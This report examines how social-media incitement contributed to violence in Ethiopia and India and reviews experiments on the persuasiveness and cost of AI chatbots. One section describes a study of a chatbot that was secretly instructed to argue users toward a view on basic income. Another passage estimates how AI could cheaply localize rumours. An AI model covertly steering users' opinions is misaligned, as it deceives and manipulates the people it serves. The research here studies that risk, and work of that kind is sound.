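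The case for a link between the posts and the murder is stronger here than in the Oromia outbreaks, because the posts gave the victim's name and said where he lived. Abrham also told Goldberg that the killers justified themselves by quoting what they had seen on Facebook. His account would be important evidence, but he is bereaved and suing the company, and no court has tested it. The government had declared a state of emergency the day before the murder, as Tigrayan forces advanced, and Tigrayans all over Ethiopia were under suspicion. Someone in Bahir Dar might have attacked a well-known Tigrayan that week without any post, though the posts may have determined which Tigrayan was killed.

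The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) notes that it and the *Observer* interviewed Ethiopian families in 2022 who also said relatives had died because of Facebook posts. Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, faced similar false accusations and is alive, though he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. Estimating the danger would require the death rate among everyone named in such posts, including those who came to no harm, and the rate among comparable people who were not named. Interviews with victims' families cannot provide either figure. Suppose attackers kill 10 of 1,000 Tigrayans named in posts and 2 of 1,000 comparable Tigrayans who were not named. Being named would then have multiplied the risk by five, even though 99 per cent of those named survived.

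The posts about Meareg targeted one person, but they were not personalized, since every reader saw the same text. They were dangerous because they combined a name, an address and an accusation, and writing them required no knowledge of the reader. AI might make such attacks more common by helping someone compile the personal details of hundreds of people, even if it wrote no more persuasively than a human. Moderation software would also have to recognise that an accusation beside a home address can be a threat even without abusive words.

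### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-rights group, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. Their demands include a formal apology for the murder and changes to Facebook's algorithm, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*. They also want more moderators and a restitution fund of about 1.6 billion dollars for victims.

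The petitioners sued in Kenya because Meta's contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts from Nairobi. Meta replied that it isn't registered in Kenya and that its terms of service require disputes to go to American courts. In April 2025, the High Court ruled that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because of the Nairobi centre, which was still operating when the petitioners filed. According to Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), the court also held that the claims concerned fundamental rights and that it could not dismiss them while the facts were in dispute. The judge sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint a larger bench.

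Meta appealed, and in October 2026 the two sides were still waiting for the Court of Appeal. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Almost four years after the petition, the case had not reached trial.

Section 230, the American law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' suit, does not bind Kenyan judges, so this case has a better chance of reaching the question of what Facebook's ranking did. Meta's records could help answer it by showing how many people in Bahir Dar saw the posts about Meareg, and whether they saw them through friends or through Facebook's recommendations. If nearly everyone who saw the posts already followed the page, the failure to delete them would matter more and the algorithm less.

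### The missing comparison

The evidence against Facebook in Ethiopia consists of testimony, leaked documents and the posts themselves. None of it compares places with heavy exposure to places with little, so it cannot show how much violence Facebook caused. Researchers have estimated this effect for hate radio in Rwanda.

A researcher could try to estimate Facebook's effect on the violence by comparing towns in Oromia that had many Facebook users before Hachalu's murder with similar towns that had few. The towns would need similar levels of violence before June 2020 and similar numbers of minority residents who could be attacked. Even then, better reporting from the connected towns could explain part of any difference. The internet shutdown would not help much because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no connected towns for comparison.

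Shutdowns during war are even more misleading as evidence. A government often cuts communications because fighting has started, so the data will show violence rising as internet access falls, even if losing Facebook did not make people violent. A shutdown can also look effective if officials order it after violence has peaked.

### Fighting and incitement in 2026

War returned to northern Ethiopia in September 2026. The TPLF had forced out Tigray's federally backed leader in May. On 20 September, it announced an alliance with six other armed and opposition groups to overthrow Abiy's party. Three days later, TPLF fighters seized the airport in Mekelle, Tigray's capital, and attacked the Afar and Amhara regions. Federal and allied forces had entered Mekelle by 4 October, according to The Irish Times' *Ethiopian government forces claim control of Tigray’s capital* (2026). Air attacks north-west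 of the city then killed at least 17 people, according to a bulletin for aid groups cited in Polity's *Airstrikes and artillery hit north Ethiopia after Tigray capital's fall* (2026). In November, Amnesty International verified 14 civilian deaths in four attacks by Ethiopian troops and an allied militia, according to ABC News' *Amnesty calls for independent war crimes probe into Ethiopian shelling in Tigray* (2026).

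These deaths came from shells and aircraft. The 2022 peace deal explains the war more simply than messaging does, because it stopped the fighting without settling who would hold power, as Alemayehu Fentaw Weldemariam argues in allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Peace Deal Is Unravelling* (2026).

Evidence on incitement this year is thin. In August, before the fighting, a commentator in allAfrica's *Media Warfare, National Consequences* (2026) complained that outlets affiliated with the ruling party were carrying nearly identical messages about the TPLF. Another, in allAfrica's *Algorithm of Neglect, Business of Extremism* (2026), accused TikTok of profiting from extremism. Neither opinion piece measures the posts or their effects. Once the fighting began, internet and other services in the war zone were largely disrupted, according to allAfrica's *No Regard for Civilians as Fighting in Ethiopia Continues*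 (2026). Online propaganda would then have reached people in other regions and abroad more easily than people near the front.

Hatred does not easily explain who joined the new alliance. It includes the Amhara Fano National Movement, although Amhara forces fought the TPLF in the last war and Amhara officials helped drive Tigrayans from their homes. Years of hostile posts did not stop leaders on both sides from joining forces against Abiy when it suited them. Their followers may feel differently, and propaganda that did little to start this war could still endanger Tigrayans living among the Amhara if the alliance breaks down.

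## WhatsApp rumours and lynchings in India

In 2017 and 2018, crowds in India beat dozens of people to death because they believed that gangs were stealing children. The false warnings spread largely on WhatsApp, which had more than 200 million Indian users by 2018. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, much of the incitement came from an army, a government or a famous activist, but the kidnapping rumours in India had no known sponsor and the killers were civilians. The Indian cases therefore give some idea of what cheap, anonymous messages can do without an organisation behind them.

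### The killings of 2017 and 2018

In an early wave of lynchings in May 2017, mobs in two adjoining districts of Jharkhand, in eastern India, killed at least six men in one night. Villagers also clashed with officers and burned two police vehicles, according to SBS's *Six lynched over child abduction rumours*. In June 2018, a crowd in the north-eastern state of Assam killed two young men, Abhijit Nath and Nilotpal Das, after a rumour that they had driven off with a boy in a black SUV. The police arrested more than 40 people, according to DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India*.

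The deadliest attack happened on 1 July 2018 in Rainpada, a hamlet of about a thousand people in the western state of Maharashtra. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp — And Destroyed A Village* describes it. Five men from a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms got off a bus to visit the weekly market, and one of them offered a biscuit to a young girl. A 22-year-old student raised the alarm, and a crowd began to beat the men. A few villagers locked the men in the council office to protect them, but the crowd broke in and killed all five.

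The defendants' lawyers said their clients had been seeing videos about kidnappers on WhatsApp for months and believed them. That account could help their defence, but villagers who faced no charges described the same fear. In Mullangi, six miles from Rainpada, people stopped going to the fields because they did not want to leave their children alone. The rumour probably became deadly in Rainpada because strangers arrived there.

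The police arrested 28 people, 26 of them between 20 and 25 years old. The killers in Tare were mostly older, settled men. McDoom linked that pattern to state backing, and no official in Rainpada approved of the attack.

The government kept no tally of such killings, so the figures come from journalists. IndiaSpend, a data-journalism outlet, counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks between January 2017 and July 2018, according to a *Wired* investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished. BuzzFeed News counted 29 deaths in 16 lynchings from May 2018, including only cases where officials blamed WhatsApp misinformation. Business Standard's *Lynching upsurge* gave 18 deaths since 23 May 2018, but it included some attacks with other motives. It also cited a *Hindustan Times* count, for almost the same weeks, of 14 deaths from messages about child-stealing. The totals differ mainly because the dates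 and definitions differ, but all point to a burst of killings in mid-2018.

We can't tell from these counts how many deaths WhatsApp caused, because they include only killings already blamed on rumours. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, before the app was common there. That is over 150 a year, compared with about 21 deaths a year in IndiaSpend's count, though the older figure presumably covers lynchings of every kind. Without the WhatsApp rumours, some of the 2018 victims might still have been killed over a different accusation. That seems less likely in Rainpada, because a village council member said the village had no history of violence.

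Most places the rumours reached had no attacks. India has about 600,000 villages. Even if the rumours reached only a tenth of them, the 69 attacks IndiaSpend counted would amount to one for every 870 of those villages.

### How one rumour travelled

One of the most damaging videos came from a child-safety campaign. In 2016, a marketing firm made a film in the style of security camera footage for Roshni Helpline, a Pakistani charity that looks for missing children. In it, two men on a motorbike snatch a boy from a Karachi street where children are playing cricket, then bring him back and unfurl a banner about how quickly a kidnapping can happen. Somebody cut off the ending, so the video appeared to show a real kidnapping.

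*Wired* links the cut version to seven deaths in Jharkhand. Karen Rebelo, an editor at the fact-checking site BOOM, noticed that the girls' headscarves in the film did not look Indian. She searched YouTube until she found a longer copy with the banner and credits, and published her findings on 23 May 2017. A year later, the same clip caused panic in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, where a mob killed an elderly woman. Two more deaths followed in Assam in June 2018. Rebelo's correction was public and accurate, but people were sharing the clip in private chats, where few were likely to see the correction.

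*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a study by Banaji and Bhat of the London School of Economics (LSE), found that messages about kidnappers had similar themes everywhere, but that their text or voiceover was adapted to the state and language. Some versions imitated bulletins from the local police. A video that circulated around Rainpada combined a Hindi voiceover with photographs of children killed in a 2013 chemical attack in Syria. In those years, somebody had to write, translate or record each version, though the work took little skill. Rebelo told *Wired* that most viral fakes were real pictures that someone had cut or put in a false context.

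Relatives and friends then spread the videos to the villages. Young people from the area around Rainpada who work or study in cities stay in their home village's WhatsApp groups and forward what they see. One group included the village council head, a police liaison and members of prominent families, who could pass the news on by word of mouth. Sakharam Pawar, the Rainpada council member, cannot read and owned only a basic phone, but had been hearing about kidnappers from neighbours for months.

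The people who forwarded these messages, rather than any software, chose who received them, and the recipients already knew and trusted the sender. WhatsApp had no feed that ranked posts as Facebook's does, and it carried no adverts in those years, so an outsider could not pay to reach the parents of a particular district. A ban on targeted advertising or a change to a ranking algorithm would therefore not have stopped the rumours from spreading.

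### Why people passed the messages on

Banaji and Bhat did their research between November 2018 and August 2019, funded by a WhatsApp award scheme. Their team spoke to about 275 users in four large states, in 65 long interviews and 16 focus groups. They also interviewed 10 experts and examined more than 1,000 messages that users had volunteered. They concluded that most of the misinformation behind mob violence spread more because of prejudice and ideology than because of ignorance or poor digital skills. The people most likely to share hateful material were technically competent Hindu men from the upper and middle castes. Police officials tended to put more weight on ignorance and poor digital skills, and one complained to *Wired* of smartphones in the hands of "an idiot".

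That conclusion is about attacks on minorities such as Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Banaji and Bhat found that people forwarded kidnapping rumours for other reasons, chiefly a general mistrust of strangers and strong trust in whoever had sent the message. Some considered it a civic duty to warn others, and some wanted to be first with local news. The study's main finding therefore does not show that religious hatred drove the child-kidnapping lynchings.

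The study relies on participants' accounts of their own motives, and those participants may not be typical because the researchers found them through local organisations and trusted contacts. It does not compare villages where mobs formed with villages where they did not. The funding could have encouraged the researchers to blame society more than the app, but they also recommended that WhatsApp limit sharing to one group at a time, a stricter rule than the company had adopted. The study's evidence on trust is particularly relevant to AI. Users repeatedly said they would accept an implausible message from someone they respected, and that respect for the sender often stopped them from reporting a message they doubted.

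In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2021) studied what they call fear speech, which presents a group as a threat to the reader's own community. They joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected a year of posts. Students marked which posts in a sample about Muslims spread fear. Including near-identical copies, the researchers found 7,845 fear-speech posts, which were versions of 1,142 messages. Fear-speech messages appeared about seven times each on average, compared with about five for other messages about Muslims, and stayed in circulation longer.

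Fewer than 300 people, about 10 per cent of those who posted fear speech, sent about 90 per cent of it, each posting about 24 times in a year. They shared groups with many other users, which may explain the spread of fear speech as well as its frightening content does. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) similarly found that caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups made up only 13 per cent of the Indian groups it covered but produced a substantial share of the viral messages.

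Saha and colleagues did not measure violence, so their work cannot show that fear speech leads to attacks. The students often disagreed about what counted as fear speech, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A survey of 119 users suggested that members of groups with fear speech were more likely to believe it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The finding that fear speech is hard to detect is firmer. It contains little abuse, so software that looks for insults misses much of it, and about half the posts flagged by the best program the researchers trained were not fear speech.

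### Police, cow protection and politics

Weak policing also helps explain why so many crowds were able to kill their victims. In Rainpada, the council member heard the commotion at about 9.30 a.m. According to *Wired*, police set out from the nearest town just after 11 and took almost an hour to arrive, by which time the men were dead. Critics of the government pointed to understaffed, corrupt and politicised police forces, and to attackers who expected no punishment. These problems are much older than the rumours, so they cannot explain why so many killings came within a few months.

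In other lynchings, vigilantes attack people, often Muslims or Dalits, whom they accuse of killing or smuggling cattle. Many Hindus hold cows sacred. Banaji and Bhat cite 127 such incidents since 2012, with 302 victims, a total that may include the injured. They report that 76 per cent of the incidents took place in states governed by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. That share means little unless we know what proportion of Indians lived under BJP state governments. If 70 per cent did, those states had only slightly more incidents than their population would predict.

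Cow-protection groups already have members and leaders, much like the standing riot networks that Brass described, so a message can summon people who are ready to act. The mobs that formed over kidnapping rumours drew in whoever was nearby, and Banaji and Bhat found no clear pattern in the caste or religion of their victims. Counting both as "WhatsApp lynchings" overstates the app's role in cow-protection attacks, because those attackers would often have found one another without it.

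Party politics is a weaker explanation for the kidnapping rumours, because no party had an obvious interest in a panic about kidnappers. The BJP did have a huge presence on WhatsApp, and in 2018 its president, Amit Shah, boasted to volunteers that they could make any message go viral, true or fake. Rohit Chopra, who studies Hindu nationalism, accused the government of blaming the app for violence that its own supporters encouraged. Prejudice of another kind did play a part in the lynchings, since the Rainpada victims belonged to a community that settled people had long shunned.

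### What the responses achieved

In July 2018, WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages and stopped users in India from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, a limit that had once been 256. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the limit's effect on networks mapped from public political groups, including 5,839 in India. They modelled a message as an infection. Everyone in a group that receives it is exposed, some of them forward it, and the limit restricts how many groups each of them can reach.

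The simulated limits slowed messages about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256, but a very contagious message could still reach nearly everyone. A group could hold 256 people, so forwarding a message to five full groups reached 1,280 people. If one in a hundred of them did the same, about 13 people would send it to some 16,600 more, ignoring overlaps between groups. In one run on the Indian network with the five-chat limit, 60 per cent of users had seen the message within 200 minutes.

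A tenfold delay could save lives if the police or village leaders used the extra time to deny the rumour. Around Rainpada, at least a week passed between the first warnings and the killings, and few people in authority seem to have used that time. The simulation covers only public groups, but the kidnapping videos also spread through private ones. No study appears to have measured whether the limits reduced lynchings. Some phones did not get the other changes. When BuzzFeed News checked a dozen phones near Rainpada, only one had the latest version of the app, because young people copied old versions from each other.

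Arrests were easier than in most riots because attackers and bystanders had filmed the violence, so the police could identify faces. But it was not until April 2026, nearly eight years after the killing of Nath and Das in Assam, that a court sentenced 20 people to life imprisonment, NDTV reported. Such a late sentence is unlikely to deter a crowd that forms in minutes, though the arrests may have been a stronger deterrent.

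The Indian government also asked WhatsApp to make messages traceable, so that the police could find whoever started a rumour. WhatsApp refused, saying that tracing would undermine its encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. New rules in 2021 required large messaging services to enable tracing, and WhatsApp challenged them in the Delhi High Court. Tracing might help against an organiser who spreads fakes on purpose, but it would help less against the Karachi video, since the first person to post it in a village group probably believed it, and anyone who re-recorded the voiceover would have started a new chain of forwards.

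Local authorities have increasingly cut off the internet. The Software Freedom Law Centre, which tracks shutdowns, counted 3 in India in 2012, 79 in 2017 and 130 in 2018 up to early December. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the political scientist Jan Rydzak examined daily records of protest in Indian districts in 2016. Violence grew more with each further day of protest during a shutdown than when people could get online, while peaceful protest showed no consistent change. Rydzak suggests that people who cannot coordinate a peaceful march turn to disorder, which needs less planning.

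As with wartime shutdowns, officials may have cut access where they already expected trouble, which would exaggerate the effect. Gaps in reporting would hide some of it. The study is about protests, and comparable research on lynchings seems to be lacking. A short shutdown would probably do little against a rumour that has already circulated for weeks, because people without phones are repeating it too. The shutdown would also make it harder for the police to deny the rumour.

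### Attacks from 2019 to 2026

The panics continued after the forwarding limits. In August 2019, police in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, opened 37 cases in a month, according to ThePrint's *Child-lifting rumours send UP mobs on thrashing spree*. They arrested 140 people, and at least three victims died. In September 2022, Alt News, a fact-checking site, found 27 attacks in 15 days, 17 of them in Uttar Pradesh. Eight of the attacks were on people with mental disabilities and six on Hindu holy men, which is further evidence that the mobs were targeting strangers more than religious enemies. Alt News traced the panic partly to videos of staged incidents.

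Jharkhand had another wave in February 2026, with 12 mob attacks in five days and one death, according to Avenue Mail's *Jharkhand on Edge*. The police said no organised kidnapping gangs existed and blamed WhatsApp messages for the panic. But two young siblings had recently disappeared in Ranchi, the state capital, and Outlook India's *Fear Of Child Kidnapping Triggers Violence Across Jharkhand* reports that the investigation turned up a gang of child traffickers. A true story like this makes later rumours much easier to believe.

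Attacks in Jharkhand continued into March, when the police rescued two more victims (Rediff, *Assaults in Jharkhand After Childlifter Rumours*, 2026). In June, a mob in the eastern state of Odisha stripped and assaulted an intern from a Delhi charity over a false kidnapping rumour, and the police arrested 20 people (Stephen, *Mob strips, molests Delhi NGO intern after kidnapping scare*). In November, men in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, tied up and beat a woman with a mental disability (Rediff, *Police Detain Three After Woman Assaulted Over Child-Lifting Rumour*, 2026).

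A real crime can also set off a mob. *Child's rape and murder in India sparks mob and police killings* (Mogul and Shah, 2026) reports that a mob killed an innocent man after a girl was raped and murdered in eastern India in July 2026. Violence against minorities has continued. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; India* records at least 64 incidents of hate speech against Muslims in the ten days after a deadly attack in Kashmir in 2025, along with assaults on Muslims in several states.

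No single count covers the whole period, so it is unclear whether lynchings have become more or less common since 2018. IndiaSpend recorded about one death for every two attacks in 2017 and 2018, whereas the Jharkhand wave of February 2026 had one death in 12 attacks. The police may now reach victims sooner. Journalists may also report minor beatings that they would have missed in 2017, which is the kind of bias Weidmann described, so it would be safer to compare deaths alone.

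### What AI would make cheaper

AI would save the most labour in adapting rumours to each place. India has more than 700 districts. If a person needed an hour per district to write a warning naming local villages, translate it and record a voiceover, covering them all would take about four months of full-time work. A language model with a synthetic voice could produce every version in a day or less, and update each one when a real child went missing nearby.

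How much AI tailoring would add depends on whether poor tailoring limited the rumours' effect. The Karachi video showed foreign clothes and a foreign street, yet people linked it to deaths in three states with different main languages, which suggests that crude material was often good enough. But this evidence covers only the places where the video worked. Many more villages received such clips and nothing happened, and some of them might have reacted to a warning that named the next village. A useful test would compare the number of strangers attacked in villages that received a version with local details and in similar villages that received a general one.

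AI would also make rumours harder to disprove. Rebelo could show that the Karachi kidnapping video was false because the complete original was on YouTube. A generated video has no original, so a fact-checker would have to rely on signs of fakery or on police records. This might make only a limited difference in practice, since the Karachi video kept circulating for more than a year after she exposed it.

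AI would change little of what made these messages dangerous, because the writing was only a small part of it. A villager believed the video because a cousin or a neighbour had sent it, and a stranger cannot easily join a group whose members all know each other. Anyone with the link can join a public political group, and AI could run hundreds of plausible accounts there, but the sender would still need people to forward the message to private groups. The attack in Rainpada also depended on five strangers arriving at a market where there was already a crowd, and on the police arriving hours too late.

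## How persuasive AI is, and what it costs

The kidnapping rumours in India spread because people trusted whoever forwarded them, even when the message was crude. AI could improve such a message or replace it with a conversation, and experiments can measure how much more persuasive either change is. In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, give some of them a persuasive message or chat and the rest something neutral, then ask again. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any difference between the groups' later answers can be attributed to the persuasion. Nearly all the statements are about policy, such as the minimum wage, and nearly all the participants are paid volunteers in Britain or the United States.

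### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI could write effective propaganda before chatbots became common. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, published in 2024, tested articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda.

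*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A persuasive chat typically moved people about 9 points further than a neutral one. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the chats more persuasive.

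| Change to the model or message | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o) and 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Extra training in persuasion, for open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
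| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Extra training in persuasion raised the effect of a small open model, one that anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A group with modest resources could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them state more facts, or things that looked like facts. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information made more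 false claims and was no more persuasive. That result comes from arguments about British policy, and it may not hold for a rumour whose false content is what frightens people.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 19,145 Americans, found that the advice to use facts made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with four models from 2025 raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

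Chatbots now also out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 debaters at changing people's minds by text. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

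The AI models won by writing more and writing faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and pace, it performed the same as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against AI and studying its replies. This suggests that AI has no special skill with short messages. Rumours that people forward to one another are short, so AI would probably only match a good human propagandist at writing them, but it would let him produce more versions.

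### The dispute over personal information

Fears about AI propaganda often centre on personalization, and the best-known evidence comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each debate took place online and lasted about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who did not have it.

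The 81.2 per cent figure is an increase in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If 30 people in 100 would have moved towards a human opponent, 81.2 per cent higher odds means that about 44 would move towards GPT-4. It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent of people, or 81 per cent more people than a human did.

The result is also old. An early version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, appeared in March 2024 with a figure of 81.7 per cent from 820 people, and developers have since replaced the model tested several times. The experiment doesn't show whether more persuasive models would gain more from personal data, or less because they do well without it.

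The main problem with the 81.2 per cent figure is that it compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the difference between machine and human. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 article reported that this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant. The data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a decrease of about 3 per cent to an increase of 128 per cent.

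Once corrected, the debate experiment hardly conflicts with the 0.4 points that Hackenburg and Tappin's team measured, because its range includes both very small and large gains. It had only 150 debates in each of the conditions being compared, too few to tell a small gain from a large one. The UK study used tens of thousands of people and tested three ways of supplying personal information, none of which added as much as 1 point. Its estimate is about a twentieth of the effect of a typical chat.

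Differences in study design may explain some of the remaining gap. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not present much evidence, and knowing its opponent's age or party may have helped it more. In the longer UK chats, people explained their reasons, and even a chatbot that knew nothing about them beforehand could respond to what they had just written. Tests of one-off messages, where the writer learns nothing from the reader, might therefore show a larger benefit from personal data than tests of conversations.

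Tests so far have not clearly shown that targeting makes AI messages more persuasive. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three trials that measured attitudes, and none found a significant difference between targeted and untargeted AI messages. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people preferred AI adverts written for their personality type about as often as human ones, by 51 to 49 per cent. When the adverts instead used general appeals, such as to authority or popularity, people preferred the AI versions by 59 to 41 per cent. These were separate experiments with different adverts, so the contrast is only suggestive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts that fitted their individual profiles. Those written by GPT-4 persuaded them no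 more than neutral text did.

This evidence favours Olejnik, who argued that language models can shift opinions without psychological profiles, over Pauwels, who stressed tailoring messages to them. But the profiles in these experiments held only facts such as age and party, or people's stated opinions. No experiment has tested messages that use what a neighbour might know, such as that a man's brother died in the last riot. People who use the same assistant for months may also reveal far more to it than these profiles held. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask models for advice every day for five days. Personalization changed how they sought advice and shared information, but the study did not test whether it made them easier to persuade.

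### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to read about or discuss a chosen topic. A chatbot secretly set up to influence its users has to wait for them to bring the topic up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such a chatbot in ordinary use. They chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, because few people have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money.

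The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue briefly against their view of basic income when a natural opening came up, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their mind.

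Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

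The first obstacle was getting people to encounter the topic. After five weeks, only a third of those assigned to covert argument had come across basic income, although the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. Other political topics came up even less, and fewer than 1 per cent of all conversations concerned the elections due that November.

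The researchers could have told the chatbot to raise the topic more often, but users would have noticed. Even the restrained version made people rate the chatbot as more biased and less willing to keep using it, by a little over 0.1 standard deviations in each case. People who think a chatbot is biased are also harder to persuade, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics.

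Lack of reach explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If each of those people's views had shifted as far as people's did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, more than five times what Velez and colleagues measured. The covert argument was also weak when it did come up, running to about 54 words in the middle of a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, but their views shifted no further.

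Timing also accounts for some of the difference, because people answered questions straight after the open conversation but might have heard the covert argument weeks earlier. In the UK study, 36 to 42 per cent of a chat's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect. The researchers cancelled their own follow-up, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

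The topic and the payments made persuasion easier than usual. But a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, which might work better. For communal violence, the more important limit is that few people who want to incite it control a popular chatbot. They can post in groups or send messages without waiting for an opportunity, as people did with the Karachi video in India. But forwarded messages lack the conversation that gives AI its largest advantage, so propagandists have to choose between reaching many people and persuading each person more.

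### What a changed mind costs

Estimates of the cost of AI persuasion depend heavily on how much it costs to get people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. In their experiments, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. Each immediately raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

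To measure the cost of starting a conversation, the researchers spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The adverts led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including about 5 cents for running the model. If each conversation raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting from a panel of survey volunteers lowered it to $48.

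For ordinary campaigning, the researchers assumed that a video advert would have only 1 per cent of its experimental effect in real life, because people ignore adverts when nobody is paying them to watch. On that assumption, the advert would gain one supporter for every 2,000 showings, at a cost of $100 per supporter if a thousand showings cost $50.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that video adverts keep only 1 per cent of their effect, which was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted. At the median guess of 14 per cent, gaining a supporter through video adverts would cost about $7. The researchers also assumed that chatbots would work as well on people who clicked an advert as on paid volunteers. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, gaining a supporter with them would cost between about $340 and $530. Chatbots therefore look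 cheaper in this estimate because the researchers treated the two methods differently. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, which would lower their cost, but not by enough to close that gap.

Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advert to 130 million Americans would gain an estimated 57,000 votes.

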